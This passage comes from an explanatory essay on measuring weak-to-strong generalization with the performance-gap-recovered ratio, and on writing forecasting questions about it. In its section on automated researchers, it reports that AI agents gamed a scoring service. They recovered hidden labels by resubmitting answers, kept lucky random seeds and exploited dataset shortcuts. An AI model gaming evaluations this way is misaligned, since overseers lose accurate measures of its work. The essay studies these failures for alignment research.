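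Halving the gain one wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, and errors in the labels raise it further. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 labels were enough to judge up to 256 supervisors correctly nine times out of ten when the same missing quantity decided every case. When each supervisor depended on a different quantity, 2 supervisors required 175 labels and 256 required 749. These simulations used artificial data, and the theory covers squared error and students that are linear in their labels, so the counts are only a rough guide to language models.

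The same idea applies easily to yes-or-no questions, where only the questions on which student and supervisor disagree affect the gain. Suppose they disagree on 20 per cent of questions, and experts check a random 100 of those and find the student right on 75. The student's estimated gain is then 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the experts instead labelled 100 questions drawn from the whole test set, the standard error would be about 4.4 points.

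A small random sample can miss rare but important cases. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous, 100 randomly chosen inputs will include no dangerous ones about 90 per cent of the time. Li and Cai show that such gaps in coverage can cause most of the error when people use the labels to choose between supervisors.

A few correct labels are enough to estimate the numerator of PGR, which is the student's improvement over its supervisor, but not the denominator. The denominator also depends on the ceiling, and training a ceiling model takes far more correct labels than checking whether the student beat its supervisor. On a very hard task, it may therefore be realistic to show that weak supervision helped, but not what share of the gap it recovered.

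All of this assumes that someone can get correct answers to a random sample of the hard questions. This is realistic when a reliable method, such as running a scientific experiment, exists but is too slow or expensive to use every time. When no such method exists, the questions people can answer will mostly be the easier ones.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

In easy-to-hard experiments, researchers deliberately train a model on those easier questions, which people can check, and score it on harder ones whose answers they know but keep out of training. If the model does well, they have some reason to expect it to do well on even harder problems.

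*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reported an early and optimistic set of results in January 2024, mainly with Llama 2 70B. Its measure, Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), resembles PGR:

SGR = (score after easy training − zero-shot score) / (score after hard training − zero-shot score)

All three scores are for the same model on hard questions. SGR starts from the model's untrained score, whereas PGR starts from the weak supervisor's score. The researchers chose the untrained baseline because, in their experiments, an untrained strong model often did much better than a trained weak one. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent untrained, 68 after easy training and 70 after hard training. Its SGR is 0.8. Starting from a weak supervisor's score of 40 instead would give 0.93.

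On four sets of questions, about school science, university subjects, general knowledge and arithmetic, SGR was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. It stayed high for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy training data could even work better than hard data when hard questions were difficult to label. On one benchmark, where hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, models did better with easy data once 10 per cent of the easy labels were wrong.

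SGR was lower when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was larger. A model that answered university science questions after seeing about ten examples in its prompt had an SGR of 74 per cent when the examples were eighth-grade questions (for students aged about 13) and 57 per cent when they were third-grade questions (about 8). The researchers couldn't rule out that their models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They also warn that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels.

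The chess experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows more clearly why extrapolation is risky. When models trained on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200, the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more, but it faded at higher ratings and was gone above 2000. Researchers who could check answers only up to 1500 would have seen steady success and no sign of the failure on harder puzzles.

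Question difficulty is also hard to measure. Chess ratings measure how difficult a whole puzzle is for people, while the models had to find only the first move. For some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues called a question easy if small models consistently got it right. They also had GPT-4 compare questions and rate their difficulty. Models trained on the questions that GPT-4 rated easiest did very well on the harder ones, but the researchers point out that noisy ratings may have let hard questions into the easy set, which could explain the result. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models. In the 2024 study, human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, were also only weakly related to each other.

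The result can also depend on whether the model learns to write solutions or evaluate them. According to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, models trained to solve easy problems often fail on harder ones, whereas reward models trained to evaluate solutions to easy problems remain useful on harder ones. This suits human oversight, since developers want reward models as well as assistants.

Easy-to-hard tests leave out the main difficulty PGR was designed to measure, which is learning from weak labels that cover the right problems but contain systematic errors. The training labels in easy-to-hard tests are correct but come from a different range of problems, so the model has to extrapolate. People supervising a superhuman model would probably face both difficulties at once. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust functions depend on a similar extrapolation.

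### Stress tests and silent failure

Canavan and colleagues tested such methods on data less tidy than a standard benchmark. They studied unsupervised elicitation, which uses no correct labels, and easy-to-hard generalization. Some methods used prompts, including one in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. Others fitted a linear probe to the model's internal activity. One such probe is fitted to find a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores.

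The researchers built datasets around three challenges:

- **Salient features other than truth.** A dataset may contain something that the model notices more readily than whether a statement is correct, such as a character's opinion in the prompt.
- **Imbalanced data.** Nearly all the available examples may be of one kind, such as harmless code.
- **Impossible questions.** Some questions have no definite answer, or none that the model can work out. A good method should give these a low confidence.

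They used Llama 3.1 8B for the first challenge and for imbalanced sets of maths solutions, Llama 3.1 70B for impossible questions, and both models for imbalanced sets of computer commands.

The model often answered based on a salient feature instead of the question the researchers had asked. In one test, it had to say whether online comments were sexually explicit. With every method except the repeated relabelling, its answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

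Imbalanced training data had mixed effects. Two of the unsupervised probes distinguished right from wrong maths solutions at least as well as before when every training example was wrong, but did much worse when every example was right. The second case is closer to most safety work, where failures are rare. On the computer commands, with 99 or 100 per cent harmless training examples, no method that learned from those examples had an ROC AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75, but only with the 70B model.

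For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, with an ROC AUC above 0.8, but none was much more confident about maths than about politics. In a March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the relabelling method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The dataset is artificial, and some methods failed on it simply because they learned to tell maths from politics.

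Combining many probes, or mixing unsupervised training with training on an easy task, sometimes helped. No method performed reliably on all three challenges.

The scores may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Such a probe finds a direction that separates two groups of statements, but it doesn't identify which group is true. The researchers chose whichever assignment gave the better score, which requires correct answers. As in Li and Cai's example, the unlabelled data were consistent with two opposite conclusions.

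Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results don't show that a student trained on weak labels would fail in the same way. The results are still relevant because researchers have mostly measured PGR on the kind of tidy, balanced data that made the failed methods look good.

Their main warning is that once such a method is in use, its failures can go undetected "until the method fails catastrophically". A failure shows up as a low score on a benchmark, but when nobody has the answers there is no score, and a method that has found the wrong feature still produces confident and consistent answers. Their example is a system that looks for AI models breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it misses most violations, its users see few reports and may conclude that there is little to find.

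Checking the answers by hand may not help if the student has learned its supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor will agree with those wrong answers. Canavan and colleagues recommend first testing methods on datasets that have known answers and reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. They caution that even their own datasets may lack a difficulty found in a real task, because nobody thought to include it.

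## What happens when researchers optimise the ratio directly

On datasets with known answers, researchers can optimise PGR directly as well as measure it. A computer can score a new training method within hours, so AI agents can search for better methods with little human help. Jan Leike and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two of the researchers had reached 0.23. The paper's first author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the earlier study of labels that a model produces for itself.

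### Nine agents and a scoring service

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The gap between them is substantial, and both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. The models saw two replies to the same request and had to pick the better one. The training data came from two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test data came partly from these and partly from two other datasets, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check whether a method works on unfamiliar data.

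Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: plain training on weak labels, training only on the supervisor's most confident labels, unsupervised elicitation, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best method recovered 0.23 of the performance gap.

The nine agents then took over, each working in its own sandbox, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. They shared their findings on a forum. The sandboxes contained no correct labels for the training or test questions. An agent could test its ideas as often as it liked by sending its predictions to a remote service, which compared them with the correct answers and returned the PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

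The comparison with people is uneven because the two authors only tuned existing methods and worked fewer hours in total, and because people also helped the agents. When all nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers. The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark quotes an example in his newsletter, *Import AI 454* (2026), which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

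### Working out when the supervisor is wrong

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Find a "better reply" direction in the strong model's internal activity, then favour students whose preferences stay the same when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct its labels accordingly | 0.78 |
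| Overlap density | Train on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train on the supervisor's more confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Relabel the data with the student, then soften the labels it learns least from | 0.62 |

The EM posterior method treats a weak label as evidence about the right answer, to be weighed against what the strong model already believes:

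1. Show the untrained strong model each pair of replies with several different prompts and in both orders. Record how strongly it favours one reply each time.
2. For each pair, note how confident the supervisor is, what the strong model thinks on average, how much its opinion varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on pairs with these characteristics. With no correct labels available, the method picks the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
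4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the weak label, the estimated error rates and the strong model's opinion into a new probability that the first reply is better.
5. Adjust these probabilities so that confident ones become sharper and uncertain ones softer, and train the student on them.
6. Replace the untrained model's opinions with the trained student's, then estimate the error rates and labels again. The method goes through this cycle of training and re-estimation twice.

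As an invented example of step 4, suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right only 60 per cent of the time on such pairs, the new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

and the label changes to A. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.31, and the label stays at B.

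The confidence loss lets the strong model's predictions override the supervisor's labels, but it gives those predictions the same weight on every question. The EM posterior method gives them more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. But it has to estimate reliability without correct answers, largely by comparing the supervisor's labels with the strong model's predictions. If both models make the same mistake, the supervisor looks reliable and the mistake stays in the labels.

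The method that scored 0.93 also relies heavily on the strong model. It starts with an unsupervised probe of the kind that Canavan and colleagues tested, then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the probe's direction means "better", picking the end that agrees with most of them. The supervisor only needs to be right more often than wrong. But if the probe finds some other salient feature, as such probes did on Canavan and colleagues' less tidy data, the weak labels may not be enough to correct it.

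### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They let themselves tune the methods' settings but not add or remove components.

| Method | Chat preferences | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
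| Agents' second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

On code, the best method still scored about twice as high as the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. The second method depends heavily on the strong model's answers before training, and these were much less accurate on code than on maths. This seriously limits its use for human oversight, because an untrained model's answers may also be a poor guide on the tasks of most interest.

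Transfer to a larger model was less successful. The researchers applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This figure can't be compared with the PGRs above because it is a gain in points, not the share of a gap recovered.

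According to the researchers, this happened because the first step of the method failed. Claude Sonnet 4's base model showed preferences between the replies that were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked in the wrong way, because they tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B" and never let the model reason first. More generally, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

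According to the technical post, the method tested on Claude Sonnet 4 was the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production. The failure is weaker evidence against the method that scored 0.97 than these two accounts suggest, though it is the only published test of any of the agents' methods at that scale.

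### Raising the score without better supervision

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that did not involve learning from a weak supervisor, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted.

Some agents exploited patterns in the data. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could judge solutions by whether they reached that answer. On code, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which showed them directly which ones were correct.

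Others exploited random variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines things like the order of the examples, produce slightly different students. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

Picking the student with the highest measured PGR inflates the reported score even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose 150 students all have a true PGR of 0.5, and their measured PGRs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 150 will score about 0.63 on average, but the same student would score about 0.5 on a fresh set of test questions.

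The scoring service also leaked information. Since PGR rises with each additional correct answer, an agent could change a single answer, resubmit and learn the right one from the change in the score. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap, correcting five answers would add only 0.025 to PGR, but an agent could correct more by putting in more effort.

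Anthropic detected such entries and disqualified them. Preventing them was harder, because agents found new tricks after the researchers closed off old ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

Partly because of these problems, the researchers ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to game, and kept maths and code for testing transfer. A method developed on chat preferences can't contain a trick designed for maths problems, so the 0.94 on maths is good evidence that the best method does more than exploit chance or the quirks of one dataset.

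#### Why out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

Researchers usually look for shortcuts by testing a model on data from a different source. For example, a model that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them will fail on photographs of cows on a beach. Wen and colleagues had such tests for all three tasks, but some methods that exploited patterns in the data passed the tests for maths and code.

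The unfamiliar test questions still had the same patterns. The maths test used problems from the AIME, a demanding school competition. Even on harder problems like these, the most common answer can still usually be right. The code test used more difficult problems from the same collection as the training data. If the same language models wrote the solutions, style would still show which solutions came from models that program well. A test on unfamiliar data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and researchers can't arrange that for a shortcut they haven't thought of.

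The scoring service also used the unfamiliar data, so agents could choose the methods and seeds that happened to do well on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. Researchers use a validation set to choose between models, so it no longer gives an unbiased score. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets, as they did with maths and code.

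### What a PGR found by search is worth

If researchers fixed a method before seeing the test data and it reached a PGR of 0.97, we could expect it to do about as well on similar data. When the same figure comes from a long search on one dataset and one pair of models, it means that at least one of the many methods tried did that well there. Some of the score may come from luck and some from features that other tasks lack. The best method's scores of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code are better guides than the 0.97 to how well it will do on a new task, but two tasks are too few to tell which score is typical.

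Scores based on correct answers also guided the agents' every choice of method, whereas Burns and colleagues considered it "cheating" to use correct labels even to decide when to stop training. The result shows that some way of training on these weak labels brings out almost all of the student's ability, but not that anyone could have found it without the answers.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which has agents improve scientific models, uses a stricter design. The agents never have access to the test data, so they have to choose between ideas using the training data or a separate validation set. Only the operator scores the result, after the search has ended. This design would have prevented the weak-to-strong agents from picking lucky seeds on the test set or extracting its labels, but not from exploiting patterns that the training and test data share. It would also be more realistic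 for a weak-to-strong experiment. Like people supervising a superhuman model, the agents would have no correct labels to consult and would have to choose their methods by other signs, such as agreement with the weak labels.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite the April experiment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric. They point out that people still have to judge whether the agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric. They expect this to become harder, because optimising research for human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Leike has a similar worry about superhuman models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he compares working on them to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

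The experiment also provides little evidence about how PGR changes with scale. It raised PGR for one supervisor-student pair, and the best method for that pair may not be the best for another. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models but might work with more capable ones. Conversely, a method that relies on the answers a strong model gives before training may fail with a weaker model. If researchers search for the best method separately at each student size, a rising PGR could reflect a longer or luckier search at the larger sizes.

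### The August follow-up

Four months later, some of the same researchers gave agents a different target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to behave better in ten respects, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and resistance to jailbreaks. They scored a method by how much of the distance to a perfect safety score it closed:

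share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

This measure resembles PGR but has no weak supervisor. Its scale runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score, so a badly trained ceiling model can't inflate the result. But a low result may mean either that the method is poor or that no training could bring a model of that size much closer to a perfect score.

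The researchers had learned from the April experiment. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the performance gap they closed, which drops sharply if any one share is low. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The agents never saw the test questions, a monitoring model read their code before it ran, and the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from them.

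The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the distance, according to the report's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods that the researchers selected with the help of that benchmark kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger.

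A further experiment shows how much this depended on having several benchmarks. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model reads), their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the distance on that benchmark, but only 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, also improved on their own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others.

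Higher scores also stopped predicting better behaviour beyond a certain point. Chen and colleagues checked a few methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns. The untrained model's Petri score for deception was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4 and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7, but the difference between the two methods is not significant. For prompt injection, the middle method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method reduced it only slightly further, to 2.1. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure and regard the pattern as an open question.

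Chen and colleagues are also more cautious than the April post about comparing agents with people. They collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for. But the people had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and is therefore biased upwards. Cheating seemed to be less of a problem than in April, judging by what the monitors found. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

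In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The two models were close in capability, with Sonnet at 156 and Opus at 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The audit also scored each attempt, so Claude Sonnet 5 could discard data that didn't work, which a weak supervisor in a PGR experiment can't do.

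## Writing a forecasting question about the ratio

People who disagree about how hard it is to align superhuman AI can't wait for the outcome to settle the argument. Developers and governments have to decide how fast to proceed before superhuman systems exist, and if the pessimists are right, the outcome may be a catastrophe. So both sides have reason to look for what forecasters call cruxes, which are questions that resolve earlier and whose answers would change somebody's mind.

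PGR suits a forecasting question because optimists and pessimists expect different trends as students become more capable. But a high PGR can also come from a tiny gap, a badly trained ceiling model or a long search for the best method, so a useful question has to be worded to rule these out.

### How to measure what a question is worth

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a systematic attempt to find cruxes. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, down from 25. The median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent,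 up from 0.10. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants proposed questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information (VOI), which is how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

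VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the person's current probability for the outcome, q is the probability of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the person's probabilities for the outcome after a "yes" and a "no". H measures uncertainty:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

H(p) is 1 at a probability of 50 per cent and 0 at certainty. Dividing VOI by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove. At 100 per cent, the answer would be as informative as learning the outcome itself.

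In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 per cent if AI learned to do this by then and fall to 15.7 per cent if it did not. Learning the answer would remove about 2 per cent of her uncertainty, which was enough to rank the question among the concerned group's best.

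| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Do three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Does a panel of experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Do evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction risk reach 5 per cent? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
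| Do four peer-reviewed studies show AI pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation? | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The question about evaluators, which names the testing organisation METR, ranked highest for reducing disagreement between the groups, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that such a small effect is partly unavoidable, because two sides who expected one question to remove most of a large disagreement would already disagree less.

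The alignment questions mattered almost entirely to the concerned group. An accepted theoretical solution would have lowered that group's median estimate from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, but the median sceptic would have stayed at 0.1 per cent. Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone by 2100, and progress on alignment doesn't affect that doubt. A PGR question could help people who disagree about alignment, but it would probably also do little for those who disagree about the danger for other reasons.

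A PGR question could fail in the same way as the question about peer-reviewed studies. The median concerned participant gave it a 65 per cent chance of a "yes" but would not have changed their estimate. One participant thought such demonstrations were easy to produce, and another thought the answer depended on who was judging.

These values are rough because they come from small groups predicting their own reactions. Dai and colleagues avoid that weakness by measuring how far prediction-market prices move when a crux resolves. They had eight language models write cruxes for 293 market questions. Even the best three models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, so a question can sound relevant and still be of little use to forecasters.

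### Questions about announcements and opinions

The best-known question on the subject is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, which is about aligning superintelligence and has a deadline of 30 June 2027. The user NMorrison opened it on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. It resolves "yes" if OpenAI declares that it has met the team's goal or has "very high confidence" that it has solved the core problems. The forecast was 1 per cent in September 2025 and still 1 per cent in June 2026, with 218 forecasters.

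A question with a 1 per cent chance of a "yes" can't be very informative, whatever its subject. Suppose someone thinks oversight is equally likely to scale or fail, and would be certain it will scale if OpenAI made the announcement. A "no" would lower their probability of success only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. On average, the question would remove about 1 per cent of their uncertainty, and less if they didn't fully trust OpenAI's judgement.

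Superforecasters rated a question with the same wording in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). On average, it removed 0.28 per cent of their uncertainty about whether AI would cause human extinction, the highest value among the ten popular platform questions in the study. The best 2030 question from the study's own interviews was about AI systems shutting many people out of things like banking or voting. It scored 3.55 per cent, although one respondent accounted for most of that. On average, the interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same year.

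Other questions depend on opinion. Metaculus also asks what percentage of alignment experts in a 2029 survey will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The forecast fell from 40.6 per cent in September 2025 to 19.8 in June 2026. Manifold, where people bet play money, asked *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027. The question's author called the criterion "subjective" and so declined to bet. It resolved "no" months before the deadline. Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, is also about superintelligence and covers statements made before 2030. It stood at 21 per cent in September 2025.

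Announcements and surveys can reflect evidence that no single experiment covers. But a company can announce a solution that doesn't work, and if a different company solves the problem, the questions about OpenAI still resolve "no". Expert opinions also tend to persuade only people who already trust the experts. In the 2023 study, each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

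Everyone can at least use the same measurement. One search for a live Manifold question that resolves on PGR found none, but it could have missed one.

### How far a result should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance to the hypothesis that oversight scales, meaning that human supervision will keep working for models far more capable than people. An experiment then produces a high PGR. How far the forecaster should move depends on how likely that result was under each hypothesis:

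new probability = (0.5 × a) / (0.5 × a + 0.5 × b)

where a is the chance of a high PGR if oversight scales and b is the chance if it fails.

| Chance of a high PGR if oversight scales | Chance if it fails | Belief after a high PGR | Belief after a low PGR | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% | 40% |

In the first case, the forecaster expects a high PGR whether or not oversight fails, so seeing one would hardly change the forecast. A low PGR would change it more but is unlikely. The second experiment is eight times as informative, entirely because a high PGR would be surprising if oversight failed.

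Strict criteria don't always help. If both chances in the second row were a tenth as large, at 0.09 and 0.02, a high PGR would still move the forecaster to 82 per cent. But a high PGR would be so rare that the experiment would remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty on average. Dai and colleagues note that VOI accounts for this rarity, which a measure based only on the ratio of the two chances would miss.

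Much of the existing evidence is closer to the first row. A high PGR on one pair of models, using balanced data that may resemble the pretraining text, is quite likely even if oversight later fails. Several changes to the design would lower that chance:

- Test a range of student sizes under one supervisor. A method that fails at large gaps can look good at a small one.
- Use problems written after the models' pretraining, and make one kind of answer much rarer than the other in the training data, as in real safety work.
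- Fix the method before the test data exists, so that nobody can find a high score by search.
- Require a gap large enough that noise can't produce a high PGR.

The range of sizes probably matters most. A November 2025 essay with the same title as OpenAI's paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, accepts that the effect is real but argues that it "clearly falls apart at some point" as the gap between models grows. Someone who holds this view would already expect good results at small gaps, so they could learn something only from how the results change as the gap grows.

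A forecaster who cares mainly about catastrophe should expect a smaller change in their forecast. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance if oversight scales and a 40 per cent chance if it fails, for an overall chance of 25 per cent. If the result bears on catastrophe only through whether oversight scales, the more informative experiment would change that forecast to about 15 per cent if PGR is high and 37 per cent if it is low. This would remove about 5 per cent of the person's uncertainty about catastrophe, roughly as much as the single best question removed for the median concerned participant in 2023. A sceptic whose estimates are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent would barely change their forecast.

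### A draft question

The draft below puts these requirements in a form a forecasting platform could use. The thresholds are judgement calls, and two sides trying to settle a real disagreement should negotiate them.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Question | On unseen problems, will PGR be at least 0.5 for the largest student, and will it fall by no more than 0.1 for each tenfold increase in student compute? |
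| Task | Judge whether a written solution is correct. There are three datasets: computer programs, maths solutions and answers to science problems. |
| Models | One open family of pretrained models, which the judge names after the method deadline. A small model supervises four students with about 3, 10, 30 and 100 times its pretraining compute. |
| Weak labels | The supervisor learns from correct labels, then labels 20,000 new solutions. Nine in ten of these are correct. Every student gets the same labels. |
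| Method | Teams submit code and all settings, including the stopping rule, by 30 June 2027. The judge picks the entry with the highest PGR on public pilot data from other model families. It may not use correct labels to train or select students. |
| Ceiling | The same pretrained model learns from correct labels for the same solutions, with every extra training stage the student gets and at least as much tuning. The judge tries full fine-tuning and a linear probe, and uses the better one. |
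| Test data | Each dataset has 3,000 solutions, half of them correct, to problems written after the method deadline. The judge keeps them private and scores each training run once. |
| Minimum gap | Supervisor and ceiling must differ by at least 10 points for the largest student and at least two others. Students with smaller gaps don't count. If too few remain, the question is void. |
| Calculation | Average the scores over five training runs. For each student, divide the total gain on the three datasets by the total gap. Fit a straight line to PGR against the base-10 logarithm of student compute. |
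| Reporting | Publish the supervisor, student, ceiling and zero-shot scores, and the shortfall in points, for every student. |
| Deadline | The judge publishes the result by 31 March 2028. If nobody runs the experiment, the question is void. |
| Judge | An evaluator independent of AI companies, which both sides name before the question opens. The UK's AI Security Institute would be one candidate. |

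The rule of scoring each run once has a precedent in chemistry. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes an automated search for better prediction methods. The researchers freeze the chosen method, retrain it from scratch and score it on the held-out test only once.

The question needs a minimum PGR as well as a limit on the slope. Without the minimum, a PGR that stayed at 0.1 for every student would count as a success. In OpenAI's 2023 results, the language tasks would probably have passed both thresholds with the confidence loss. Chess would have failed because PGR fell towards zero for the largest students, and the ChatGPT preference data would have failed because PGR was low throughout. Since known results fall on both sides, neither answer to the draft question is certain in advance.

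The limit on the slope allows for noise. With 9,000 test solutions, accuracies around 80 per cent and a 10-point gap, the choice of test questions alone gives each PGR a standard error of about 0.05. If all four students count, the slope's standard error is also about 0.05, so a flat trend would rarely appear to fall by more than 0.1 per tenfold increase. Differences between training runs add further error, which averaging five runs reduces.

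The judge should also publish the shortfall, because it can grow even when the question resolves "yes". Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling rises from 72 for the smallest student to 90 for the largest, and PGR falls only from 0.75 to 0.70. The shortfall then triples from 3 points to 9, growing by about four points per tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who thinks the shortfall matters more than PGR could write a second question on the same experiment, asking whether the shortfall grows by more than, say, two points per tenfold increase.

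### What each side could accept

An optimist could accept the rule that any team can submit a method, and the threshold of 0.5, since the best methods have exceeded it on several tasks. The obvious complaint is that the supervisor is a very small model that labels everything, including solutions beyond its ability, while people could skip those or ask for a critique. An optimist might also object that one fixed method has to work at every student size, when developers would adapt it. A bad method or a hopeless supervisor could then produce a "no", and an optimist might put the chance of that at 40 per cent even if oversight scales.

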